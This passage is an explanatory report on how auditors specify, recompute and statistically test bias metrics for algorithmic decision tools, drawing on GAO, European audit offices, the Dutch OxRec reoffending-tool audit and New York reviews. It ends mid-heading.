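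GAO suggests comparing a system's accuracy across demographic groups as an example of an output test. This test would not be enough for the hiring tool. The tool's accuracy is 85% for group A and 87% for group B, so it looks slightly better for group B, even though its impact ratio is 0.69.

One forum participant told GAO that an organisation should assess its data against its own definition of bias, written with the system's likely effects in mind. A definition that fits the system is more useful than a generic one, but the organisation can also write a definition that it will pass. An auditor therefore has to judge the definition before looking at the result.

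GAO deliberately set no level of acceptable performance in the framework, because so much depends on what a system is for. An auditor who follows the framework can conclude that the employer defined, justified and documented its metric properly, but needs another standard to judge whether 0.69 is acceptable.

GAO's page on AI still presents the framework with the same four principles of governance, data, performance and monitoring. In later testimony to Congress, GAO set out the framework's key practices for the Department of Veterans Affairs and described how the department uses AI. The testimony recommended the framework but, as a summary of earlier work, did not test a bias metric against it. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the framework as a resource in its playbook on measuring AI risks and repeats one of the framework's questions about data quality word for word.

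According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, GAO found that the White House budget office had not clearly explained how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information. Bias audits often need such information, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities.

### The five audit offices' white paper

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published *Auditing machine learning algorithms* in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It covers machine learning in public administration, a narrower field than that of GAO's framework. The announcement by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an audit catalogue with risk-based audit proposals and a tool that turns the catalogue into a questionnaire for a particular audit.

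The participating offices differ slightly on how much technical skill an auditor needs. A Norwegian auditor writing in INTOSAI Journal argues that much of the work resembles any audit of project management, and that good documentation reduces the need for specialists. NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* tells auditors to understand common coding languages and use suitable software. The British advice seems safer for a bias metric, because a generalist can check that a definition exists, but someone must be able to run the code to check that it produces the published figure.

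Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, has published audit questions based on the white paper and on a Dutch framework. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* covers group tests, counterfactual tests and individual tests. Individual tests check whether a system treats similar cases alike, but auditors use them less because it is hard to measure how similar two cases are. In a group test, the groups should be alike in all relevant respects. An auditor might then count how many women and how many men a system wrongly selects for an inspection.

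Riksrevisjonen mainly uses the group test because it is easy to calculate and to relate to Norwegian equality law. It rejects the idea that a system is fair simply because its inputs exclude protected characteristics. Norwegian administrative law also forbids treating businesses differently without justification, so an auditor may have to compare groups of companies, for instance when software selects which ones to inspect.

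GAO's practices and the Norwegian questions overlap heavily on data quality, documentation and monitoring. The white paper explains more clearly why a well-measured system can still go wrong. It warns that developers optimise a numeric score and neglect compliance, transparency and fairness. NAO points out that the people who build a model almost never own it within the decision-making process, and the owners may not tell the builders what they need. Public bodies that lack expertise may also adopt a commercial model without understanding how to maintain it or keep it lawful.

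An overall accuracy score can hide bias against one group. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide*, published in May 2026, gives a recruitment example in which an automatic alert goes off if the model's accuracy falls below 80%. The hypothetical employer's tool is right about 1,024 of its 1,200 applicants, or 85.3%. If the tool instead rejected everyone in group B, it would still be right about the 140 unqualified people in that group, so its overall accuracy would fall only to 82.5% and the alert would not go off. The example also includes a second alert for "unusual patterns" in the decisions, which could catch the problem, provided somebody had defined a low selection rate for one group as an unusual pattern.

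### Technical standards in December 2026

Technical standards could supply the missing pass mark, but so far they have not. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) reviewed the guidance available to national audit offices and found no standard AI audit requirements for the public sector.

CEN and CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) is the European edition of a 2021 report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It describes techniques for measuring bias at every stage of a system's life, from data collection to use. Because it is a technical report, it imposes no requirements, so an auditor can use its methods but can't find a company in breach of it.

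According to *Standardised bias?*, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible sources of bias and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate certain biases. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to the European standards bodies, whose standard on the subject was still a draft in December 2026. The German standards institute DIN's entry for it, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), lists the draft as prEN 18283, dated November 2026.

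The draft will contain requirements, and it covers bias from data and from choices about the algorithm. Its published scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording has the same weakness as the suggestion at GAO's forum that organisations use their own definition of bias, because a vendor that never specified equal selection rates could argue that a gap in selection rates is not an unwanted bias. There is no particular metric or pass mark in the scope.

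To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote when the public consultation, called the enquiry, goes well. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they do this with the bias standard, its first edition could contain a way of measuring bias that experts have already objected to.

Related standards have taken some time to get through these stages:

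- The drafters of the risk management standard finished their text in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version for the enquiry, came out in May.
- The vote on CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) closed in June 2026, roughly seven months after the planned start of its enquiry.

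If the bias standard moves at the second standard's pace, it would be ready around mid-2027, about half a year before the rules for many high-risk systems apply. Until then, an agency has to write down the missing details itself.

### A metric specification

A metric specification is a written definition of a metric, complete enough for another person to recompute it. Agencies can get help with parts of it. *Fairness Workflow*, for example, describes software for auditors that asks the user up to four questions about the data and the audit, selects a fairness measure based on the answers, and only then evaluates the algorithm. Choosing the metric before seeing the results makes it harder to pick the most flattering one. But the formula is only one of ten items that an auditor needs.

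The version below covers the hypothetical employer's tool. The counts are the same as before, and the dates, names and version numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and population | The tool's recommendation to a recruiter. Everyone who applies for an advertised post, including people whom an earlier question or filter turns away |
| Groups and comparison group | Groups A and B, as stated by applicants on a monitoring form. The comparison group is the one with the higher selection rate, here group A |
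| Formula | Impact ratio: (62/200) ÷ (450/1,000) = 0.69 |
| Data source and dates | The tool's decision log, matched to the monitoring form by application number. Applications received from 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
| Missing values | CVs the tool cannot read count as not recommended. Applicants who state no group stay out of the ratio, and the report gives their number and selection rate |
| Threshold | The tool recommends applicants who score 60 or more out of 100 |
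| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the ratio, calculated on the logarithmic scale: 0.55 to 0.86 |
| System version | Scoring model 4.2 with CV reader 2.1, unchanged throughout the period |
| Responsible person | The head of recruitment approves the definition, and a named analyst computes the figure |
| Result that triggers action | Ratio below 0.80: investigate and publish an explanation within 30 days. Whole interval below 0.80: stop using the tool until the employer has fixed or justified the disparity |

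Several entries involve choices that change the result. The third analyst found that leaving out 20 unreadable CVs from group B would raise the ratio to 0.77. Counting them as rejections makes more sense here, because an applicant whose CV the tool can't read gets no recommendation. The threshold belongs in the table because the same model can produce a very different ratio at another threshold.

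The specification should name individual records as the data source wherever the law allows. In audit simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, trimming or anonymising individual records could strongly increase errors in group metrics. An auditor who receives only the two selection rates also cannot check how the analyst handled unreadable CVs.

The uncertainty entry needs a named method because different methods give slightly different ranges. This one uses the standard formula for a ratio of two proportions:

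$$0.69 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-0.45}{450}+\frac{1-0.31}{62}}} \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.86$$

The first fraction under the square root comes from group A and the second from group B. The second is about nine times as large, so almost all the uncertainty comes from group B, the smaller group.

The interval includes 0.80, so the employer has to decide on the trigger in advance. If it waited for the result, the vendor could correctly argue that the true ratio might be above 0.80, and a rejected applicant could correctly reply that the measured ratio is well below it. Under the rule in the table, the employer must investigate and explain the disparity but may keep using the tool in the meantime. Another agency might reasonably set a stricter rule, particularly if the decision concerned benefits or detention.

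GAO's monitoring practices support the entries on version and responsibility. They include keeping change logs that link corrective actions to versions of the system, documenting an acceptable range of drift (change in the data or in the model's behaviour), and setting the monitoring frequency according to how much harm a wrong output could do. The employer should therefore also set a date for the next calculation, and repeat it early if the vendor updates the model. The responsible person should work for the employer, even though the vendor may understand the model better, because the employer makes the hiring decisions and, according to the white paper, can't assume that the vendor knows what the employer needs.

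### The box-ticking objection

Critics worry that organisations could meet a fixed specification on paper without reducing bias. If the specification counted only the applicants who reach the tool, an employer could add an online questionnaire that turns away 50 people from group B, none of whom the tool would have recommended anyway. The tool would then assess 150 people from group B instead of 200 and recommend the same 62, so its impact ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.92 even though nobody in group B was better off.

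Audit offices can create a similar problem when they combine their own findings. Riksrevisjonen rates each question low, medium or high, converts the ratings to 0, 0.5 or 1, and reports the total as a percentage for each ethical principle. Its list for equal treatment has six questions, the last being whether the data and model lead to discrimination. A purchased system could rate high on the first five questions and low on the last, and still score 83%. Riksrevisjonen presents the percentage as an "activity level". That is a reasonable measure of how much an organisation is doing, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how fairly the system treats people.

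Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* argues that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy or do a job that nobody should have automated. The article also describes "bias laundering," which can happen without anyone intending it. Officials turn a political choice into a technical target, an auditor confirms that the system meets it, and the audit then gives the choice authority in the eyes of the public.

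Vague requirements are even easier to satisfy on paper, which is the best reply to the first worry. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "audit" can currently mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review with access to the data, so organisations can easily claim more scrutiny than they had. The questionnaire trick fails under the specification in the table, because the population includes people whom an earlier filter turns away. The employer could rewrite that entry, but the head of recruitment would have to approve the change and an auditor could ask why.

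An OECD paper on how competition authorities can investigate algorithms recommends setting out how often audits take place, what results are acceptable and what happens if an organisation falls short. It gives the example of Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over race and gender bias in the display of housing advertisements. The settlement specified the harm, a statistical measure of it, a reporting schedule and thresholds that Meta had to meet.

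None of this answers the charge of bias laundering, since an agency could write a flawless specification for a system that serves an unjust policy. Auditors therefore need to treat the specification as a minimum and examine the system's purpose separately. Some guidance already covers more than the metric. The EDPB, the EU's data protection board, issued a *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), and Brand and colleagues quote the board as wanting auditors to inspect a system in its real setting, with the data it uses and the people it affects. GAO's auditors ask whether an organisation still needs the system and whether it has set conditions for retiring it. For the hiring tool, that means asking whether recruiters could read the 1,200 applications themselves.

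## How auditors check a reported figure against the system in use

A metric specification describes how the employer calculated an impact ratio of 0.69. It doesn't show that the software works as designed, or that recruiters still use the version the analyst measured. Auditors check both by re-performance, using the underlying data and system.

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes such a check in detail. The inspectors examined OxRec, a tool that estimates whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. Probation staff entered 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug misuse, and the software returned a percentage and a label of low, medium or high risk. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the results went into reports for prosecutors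 and judges. The inspectors concluded that the software had calculated the score incorrectly since its introduction in 2018.

### Confirming the version and tracing the data

An auditor starts by establishing which system produced the figure. The hypothetical employer's specification names scoring model 4.2 with CV reader 2.1. The auditor compares those version numbers with the change log and with the version recorded beside each decision. If the vendor supplies a copy of the model, the auditor can also compare its hash with that of the copy on the employer's server. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. If the versions differ, the 0.69 may describe a tool the employer no longer uses. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook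 during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice.

Version records are reliable only if the organisation controls who can alter the software. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organisations did not know which members of staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor of such an organisation can't rule out an unrecorded change, even if the change log looks complete.

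The OxRec inspectors read the source code and the functional design. They used the code's history, stored in the version control system, to date the defects back to 2018. Without that history, they could only have said that the software was wrong in 2025.

Next, the auditor traces the data in both directions. The auditor picks a sample of rows from the employer's decision log and finds the original application and monitoring form for each. This can reveal applicants the analyst put in the wrong group. The auditor then picks a separate sample from the applications and looks for each one in the log. Only this second check can reveal applicants missing from the log, such as people whose CVs the tool couldn't open.

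The auditor also has to check what each entry means. OxRec's developers at the University of Oxford counted anyone with at least four hours of paid work a month as employed. Dutch probation staff also counted voluntary work and looking after children. According to the inspectors, the definitions differed for 11 of the 13 characteristics, so staff could fill in the form exactly as instructed and still enter data the formula was not built for.

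The formula itself traces back to Sweden. The developers had estimated its parameters, which set how much each characteristic counts, from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch services applied it to prisoners, to convicted people outside prison and to suspects whom no court had convicted. They first asked the developers to test it on data about 15,401 Dutch people. If one person who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, the one who reoffended had the higher score 75% of the time in Sweden, but only 68% of the time in the Dutch test. The tool also greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developers scaled everyone's estimate down by the same factor, which corrected the average but left the Swedish parameters unchanged.

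### Recomputing the figure

The auditor can now recalculate the metric. The counts in the employer's log match those in the specification, so the ratio is 0.69, as reported. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the tool should have recommended those particular people. Anyone who divides the logged totals will get the same ratio even if the software makes the wrong decisions.

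A fuller re-performance therefore recomputes the decisions as well. The auditor runs the applicants' data through a separate program written from the published design, because reusing the vendor's code would also reproduce any mistakes in it.

OxRec was well suited to this check because its developers had published the formulas and parameters. The inspectors found three defects in the probation services' software:

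- It applied the formula for detained people to people who were not detained, and the other way round. This made the estimates too high for people outside detention and too low for those in it.
- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because the formulas were swapped, these people got the right formula by accident. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong one.
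- It used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the parameter for drug misuse in the estimate of general reoffending. In this kind of model, the published number multiplies a drug user's estimated rate of reoffending by about 1.77 ($e^{0.571}$), and the number in the software by about 1.67.

The services had also left out two characteristics from the original tool. They dropped migration background to avoid treating people differently by ethnicity, and gave everybody 30.75% of its parameter because that share of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. They had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software scored everybody as having none. Staff who knew of an illness could not enter it, and people with these illnesses received estimates that were too low. According to the inspectors, the proper way to remove a characteristic is to retrain the model, because the parameters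 depend on one another.

### Running the auditor's own cases

Past applications may not include the cases that would reveal a fault. An auditor of the hiring tool might submit CVs that should score 59, 60 and 61 to check the threshold, or the same CV in two file formats. The auditor writes down the expected answer before submitting each case, because almost any answer can look plausible afterwards.

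A single test case could have exposed the problem with OxRec in 2018. Its estimates always differed from the intended ones, though sometimes by less than a rounding error, so a tester who calculated a few people's scores by hand would very probably have noticed. The inspectors found that the services had too few software tests to catch the mistake.

OxRec accepts a limited set of answers, so the inspectors then generated every possible combination, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated each result twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did it.

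| Label from the Dutch software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2, with some errors above 15 points.

The simulation gives a very rare combination of characteristics the same weight as a common one, so the share of real people with the wrong label could be higher or lower than 21%. Public accounts present the results as shares of real cases. The inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), refers to "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", and DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". The DutchNews.nl wording also suggests that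 OxRec was right the other 80% of the time, which the simulation could not show because it compared the software only with its own design. Even software that followed the design correctly would have mispredicted many people.

### Comparing the results with live decisions

The system an auditor tests may differ from the one in everyday use. To check, the auditor takes a random sample of live decisions from the log, runs the same inputs through the audited version and looks for mismatches. If a share $d$ of live decisions differs from the audited version, the chance of finding at least one mismatch in $k$ comparisons is

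$$1-(1-d)^k$$

If the system in use decides 5% of cases differently from the system behind the reported figure, an auditor who compares 20 decisions has a 64% chance of finding a mismatch, and one who compares 50 has a 92% chance. A mismatch may have an ordinary cause, such as an update that reached one office late, but the auditor needs an explanation for each one.

Rerunning OxRec's logged cases could also replace the simulated 21% with a count of real people. This looks feasible, since the inspectors say the services could have retrained the tool on data collected since 2018. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response, says it is impossible to establish afterwards whether the errors changed the advice staff gave, because nobody can reconstruct their judgement. That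 is a fair point about the advice, but auditors could count the wrong labels without reconstructing anyone's judgement.

Live records also show what people do with a score. Probation staff reached the same risk label as OxRec in 78% of cases. The software showed them the score just before it asked for their own conclusion, and a training podcast told them that their judgement alone was as reliable as tossing a coin. The 78% agreement doesn't measure how often the score changed somebody's mind, because the staff and the tool used many of the same facts. Measuring that would require the software to record the staff member's judgement before displaying the score. A bias audit would benefit from the same change, since a disparity in scores may grow or shrink once people respond to them.

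### What each level of access allows

Few auditors get everything the OxRec inspectors had. The table shows what each kind of access adds.

| The auditor has | The auditor can conclude | The auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: answers to submitted cases | How the tested interface treats those cases, and whether the answers change with a protected characteristic | Whether live users get the same answers, or why a disparity exists |
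| Data: individual inputs, decisions and groups | Whether the published metric follows from the records | Whether the records are complete, or the software correct |
| Code, design and version history | Whether the software does what its design says, and since when | How many real people an error affected |
| Live logs | Which version made each decision, what it decided and, if staff record it, what they did next | Whether the design or the recorded outcomes are valid |

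Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that answers from a single company-run interface support a conclusion about that interface only. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot get around this limit by asking more questions. The paper proposes comparing the answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as a record of what ordinary users see.

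The two sources will rarely match perfectly. In an experiment on a standard dataset about adults' incomes, the researchers linked them by guessing gender from names, which was right 94.2% of the time. At that rate, even an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor has to look for more mismatches than guessing errors would explain. With 127 comparisons out of 750 total queries, the method detected a simulated discrepancy 70% of the time, so it is useful when an auditor can't get the logs but is a weak substitute for them. The auditor must also estimate the guessing error from independent data, such as a census, not from the company's own figures.

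### Errors a bias metric would have missed

A bias metric compares groups, so it can miss an error that affects all of them. Suppose a correct risk tool labels 50% of detained people and 30% of everyone else as high risk, but a programming mistake makes it label 40% of both. Two ethnic groups each have 1,000 members, 400 of whom are detained. The correct tool labels 38% of each ethnic group as high risk, and the faulty one labels 40% of each. The metric shows no difference between the ethnic groups with either tool, although the faulty one gives at least 100 people in each group the wrong label.

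Now suppose that 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second are detained. The correct tool would label 42% of the first group and 38% of the second as high risk, while the faulty tool still labels 40% of both. Here the mistake hides a disparity, and fixing the mistake would make the tool look worse on the metric.

The effect of OxRec's real errors on ethnic groups is unknown, but a comparison of selection rates could have missed the errors in the same way. Comparing predictions with later reoffending might have revealed the swap if auditors had separated detained from non-detained people. A bias audit has no particular reason to do that, because detention is not a protected characteristic. The missing data on mental illness would have been even harder to find. Disability is a protected characteristic, but OxRec's records did not show who had a severe mental illness, so auditors could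 not have used them to compare people with and without one.

Checking the code alone can miss a disparity between groups. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The probation services replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score had minimal impact, changing the estimates by 0–2% on average. The Dutch human rights institute classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality and accepts them only under strict conditions. The inspectors found that the services had not met those conditions and had taken no steps since 2020 to measure a possible disparity. A line-by-line review of the software would have found both characteristics working as designed, so auditors would have needed to compare groups to see how much difference they made.

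Software that calculates scores correctly can still be poorly tested. The inspectors found that the software for three other tools, which the services use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, calculated each score correctly. But only one had been tested on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002.

The inspectors told the probation services about their first findings in July 2025. The services repaired the swap that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. When asked in parliament about the delay, the responsible minister answered that staff needed time to prepare new working arrangements (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*). During the pause, colleagues may check each other's assessments instead. The services want to verify the whole implementation before using OxRec again, which is sensible because two of its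 errors partly cancelled each other out.

### What other public audits found

Many public audits find problems well before anyone recomputes a score. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2022 that only three of the nine government algorithms it examined met all its basic requirements. The three that passed help decide whether people are medically fit to drive, match traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and check the regularity of benefit payments. The auditors chose the nine partly for their risk and their impact on the public, so the result doesn't show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

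Two of the failures directly concern bias. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs and could not independently verify that it worked correctly. The auditors said this could lead to discrimination. If the software rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often, for example, the office would have had to rely on its supplier to notice.

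The Court of Audit also warned that switching off an algorithm carries risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, who audits state agencies, published a review of AI governance in April 2025 and summarised it in an article reposted in NYPPL's *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems* (2025). Agencies had no specific procedures for testing the accuracy and fairness of their AI systems. One had never tested the accuracy of the voice recognition software it used to confirm people's identities. Officials responsible for AI companion devices for older people said the vendor owned the performance data and the recordings. An auditor of those devices could therefore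 have trouble getting even the second level of access in the table.

The review covered four agencies, none of which had regularly audited its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*). The Department of Motor Vehicles disputed some of the findings and said it had procedures for testing its document-checking system. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the state's AI policy had only two sentences on managing bias.

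The state also had no inventory of its AI systems, and auditors can't check a system they don't know exists. A later law required agencies to disclose their tools. According to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public by July 2026. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but one agency that used facial recognition had told the Comptroller's auditors it had no AI, because it did not think facial recognition counted.

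New York City has made somewhat more progress. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the Comptroller found that the city had partially implemented all three recommendations from a 2023 audit. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had still not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. The city also relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments remained voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). These reviews, like the Comptroller's separate audit of the city's hiring-tool law, examine oversight and don't provide a bias figure for any system.

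### Estimates that hold for every model that fits the answers

An auditor without access to the code or logs may still be able to give a mathematical guarantee. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof to within $\varepsilon$ if every model consistent with the observed answers has a true disparity within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate:

$$\max_{h \in V} \left| \mu(h) - \hat{\mu} \right| \le \varepsilon$$

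Here $V$ is the set of models the auditor considered possible that would have given the same answers to the audit's questions, $\mu(h)$ is the true difference in selection rates under model $h$, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the auditor's estimate. The estimate then remains valid even if the company later changes its model, provided the new model is also in $V$.

Ordinary random sampling doesn't provide this guarantee. Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool submits 100 of group B's 200 applications, chosen at random, and the tool recommends 31. Then 31% is a reasonable estimate of group B's selection rate under the tool that gave those answers. But if the auditor knows nothing about how the tool works, a model that gives the same answers could reject all of the other 100 applicants or recommend them all. Group B's selection rate under such a model could therefore be anywhere from 15.5% to 65.5%.

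An auditor who knows something about the tool's design can narrow the range by choosing cases carefully. Suppose the tool recommends everyone who scores at or above a single threshold, a whole number from 1 to 100, and the auditor can calculate each applicant's score. The auditor first submits an application that scores 50. If the tool recommends the applicant, the threshold is 50 or lower; otherwise, it is higher. Each further case, chosen the same way, roughly halves the remaining possibilities, so seven cases are enough to find the threshold. The auditor can then calculate every group's selection rate exactly.

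Yan and Zhang's method applies the same idea to more complicated models. After each answer, the auditor discards the models that no longer fit and picks the next case to narrow the range of possible disparities. Once that range is no wider than $2\varepsilon$, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint.

Choosing cases deliberately can require far fewer queries than sampling them at random. With random sampling, the number of cases needed for an ordinary estimate grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so reducing the margin from five percentage points to one takes about 25 times as many. For some simple models, the number of chosen cases grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. However, choosing the cases takes more computation. Finding the best possible sequence of questions is impractical, so Yan and Zhang also offer a more practical method that may need somewhat more queries. The guarantee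 also depends on knowing the family of models the company might use, so the seven answers would no longer guarantee anything if the vendor replaced the single threshold with a neural network.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes another use of prior knowledge, in which the auditor collects cases with known correct answers and checks whether the company's answers are about as accurate as a serious tool's should be. For the hiring tool, experienced recruiters could grade several hundred CVs before the audit. If the tool's answers disagreed with the grades far more often than expected, the auditor would investigate before trusting the impact ratio. The paper proves that prior knowledge gives no protection if the company also has it, so the dataset must stay private. The method is expensive because the agency has to pay for the grading.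 Keeping the dataset private also means that others can't check the cases. The agency must also decide how much disagreement to tolerate, since a strict limit could cast suspicion on an honest company with an unusual but legitimate tool, and a loose one would miss real discrepancies.

Auditors need less prior knowledge when their queries are hidden from the company. Under the protocol from Godinot and colleagues, the company has to answer many more cases than the auditor needs. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique, to read a chosen subset of the answers without revealing which ones to the company. An extension lets the auditor confirm that the company has not changed its answers in the meantime. Because the company doesn't know which answers will be read, it would have to falsify more of them to affect the result, so a fixed number of checks against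 independently known answers is more likely to find a false one.

Most of the burden falls on the company, which must process the extra cases. The researchers found the amount of computation manageable and did not need to modify the model. An agency would still need the legal power to impose the protocol and staff who could run it. An agency that can already demand code and logs would do better to start with the simpler checks. A manipulation-proof estimate of OxRec's disparity would have accurately described the software with its swapped formulas, but it would not have revealed the error.

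## Sample size and the level at which results are grouped

An auditor can recompute an impact ratio exactly and still not know whether the tool or chance produced it. The hypothetical employer's 0.69 comes from 1,200 applications. A smaller employer with the same tool might receive 120, and chance could move its ratio above or below 0.80. The result also depends on how the analyst groups the applications. A vendor that screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank can report one combined ratio or one for each employer, and the tool may meet the 0.80 threshold on the combined ratio but miss it on the separate ones.

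### Testing whether chance could explain a gap

The two-proportion z-test compares the gap between two selection rates with the gaps that chance alone tends to produce:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is their combined selection rate. The denominator is the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap when the true rates are equal. Analysts usually call a gap statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time.

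For the hypothetical employer, $\hat{p}$ is 512/1,200, or 42.7%, and the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. The 14-point gap is 3.65 times the standard error. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in 4,000 audits.

The smaller employer has 100 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, and the tool recommends 45 and 6 of them. The impact ratio is 0.67, slightly worse than before, but the standard error is 12.1 points and $z$ is only 1.24. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. If the tool had recommended two more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.89 and the employer would have passed the four-fifths rule.

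| Applicants (A and B) | Recommended (A and B) | Impact ratio | z | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 45 and 6 | 0.67 | 1.24 | 0.33 to 1.35 |
| 1,000 and 200 | 450 and 62 | 0.69 | 3.65 | 0.55 to 0.86 |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 45,000 and 44,000 | 0.98 | 4.50 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The last row has the highest $z$ and the smallest disparity. With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, therefore argues that courts should replace significance tests with flexible tests of reasonableness when datasets are very large. But an auditor would struggle to recompute a judgment of reasonableness. A simpler remedy is to flag a gap only if the ratio is below 0.80 and $z$ is at least 1.96, so that it must be both large and unlikely to be due to chance.

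The confidence intervals use the formula from the metric specification. If many auditors drew separate samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The small employer's interval runs from group B being recommended a third as often as group A to a third more often, so its ratio of 0.67 is weak evidence about which group, if either, the system favors.

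The larger employer's interval includes 0.80 but excludes 1, so the auditor can at least be confident that the tool recommends group B less often. The ordinary z-test only checks whether the two rates are equal. To test against the four-fifths line, the auditor compares group B's rate with 80% of group A's:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.45 - 0.31}{\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{200} + 0.8^2 \times \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{1{,}000}}} \approx 1.43$$

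A vendor could correctly quote a $z$ of 1.43, which falls short of 1.96, while a claimant correctly quotes 3.65 from the same data, because they are testing different claims. The specification should state which claim to test.

### Statistical power and small groups

Power is the probability that a test will detect a disparity of a given size if it exists. Suppose the tool's true selection rates are 45% for one group and 31% for another. With 1,000 applicants in the first group and 200 in the second, the z-test has about a 96% chance of finding a significant gap. With 100 and 20, it has about a 20% chance, so about four out of five employers with that few applicants would report no significant difference. They would be wrong to conclude that the tool treats the groups equally.

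Many researchers aim for 80% power. Here that would take about 570 applicants from group A and 114 from group B. Extra data on the larger group barely helps. If the small employer had 1,000 applicants from group A but still only 20 from group B, the test's power would rise from 20% to 22%.

An audit that finds no significant disparity should therefore report the smallest disparity it could have detected. At the small employer, the gap would have been significant only if the tool had recommended four or fewer of the 20 people in group B, a ratio of 0.44 or less.

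Intersecting groups, such as older women or Black men, are smaller still, but failing to report them separately can hide a disparity completely. For example, a tool might assess 100 men and 100 women in each of groups A and B. It recommends 40 men and 60 women from group A, and 60 men and 40 women from group B. The selection rate is 50% for both groups and both sexes, yet women in group B are recommended only two-thirds as often as women in group A.

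Splitting the data into more groups also makes the four-fifths rule harder to pass, because the rule compares every group with whichever one has the highest rate. If a tool's true recommendation rate is 50% for every group and each group has 50 applicants, the highest of four observed rates will average about 57% by chance. With eight groups, it will average about 60%. A typical group's ratio to the highest rate drops from 0.87 to 0.83 even though the tool hasn't changed.

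### Correcting for many tests

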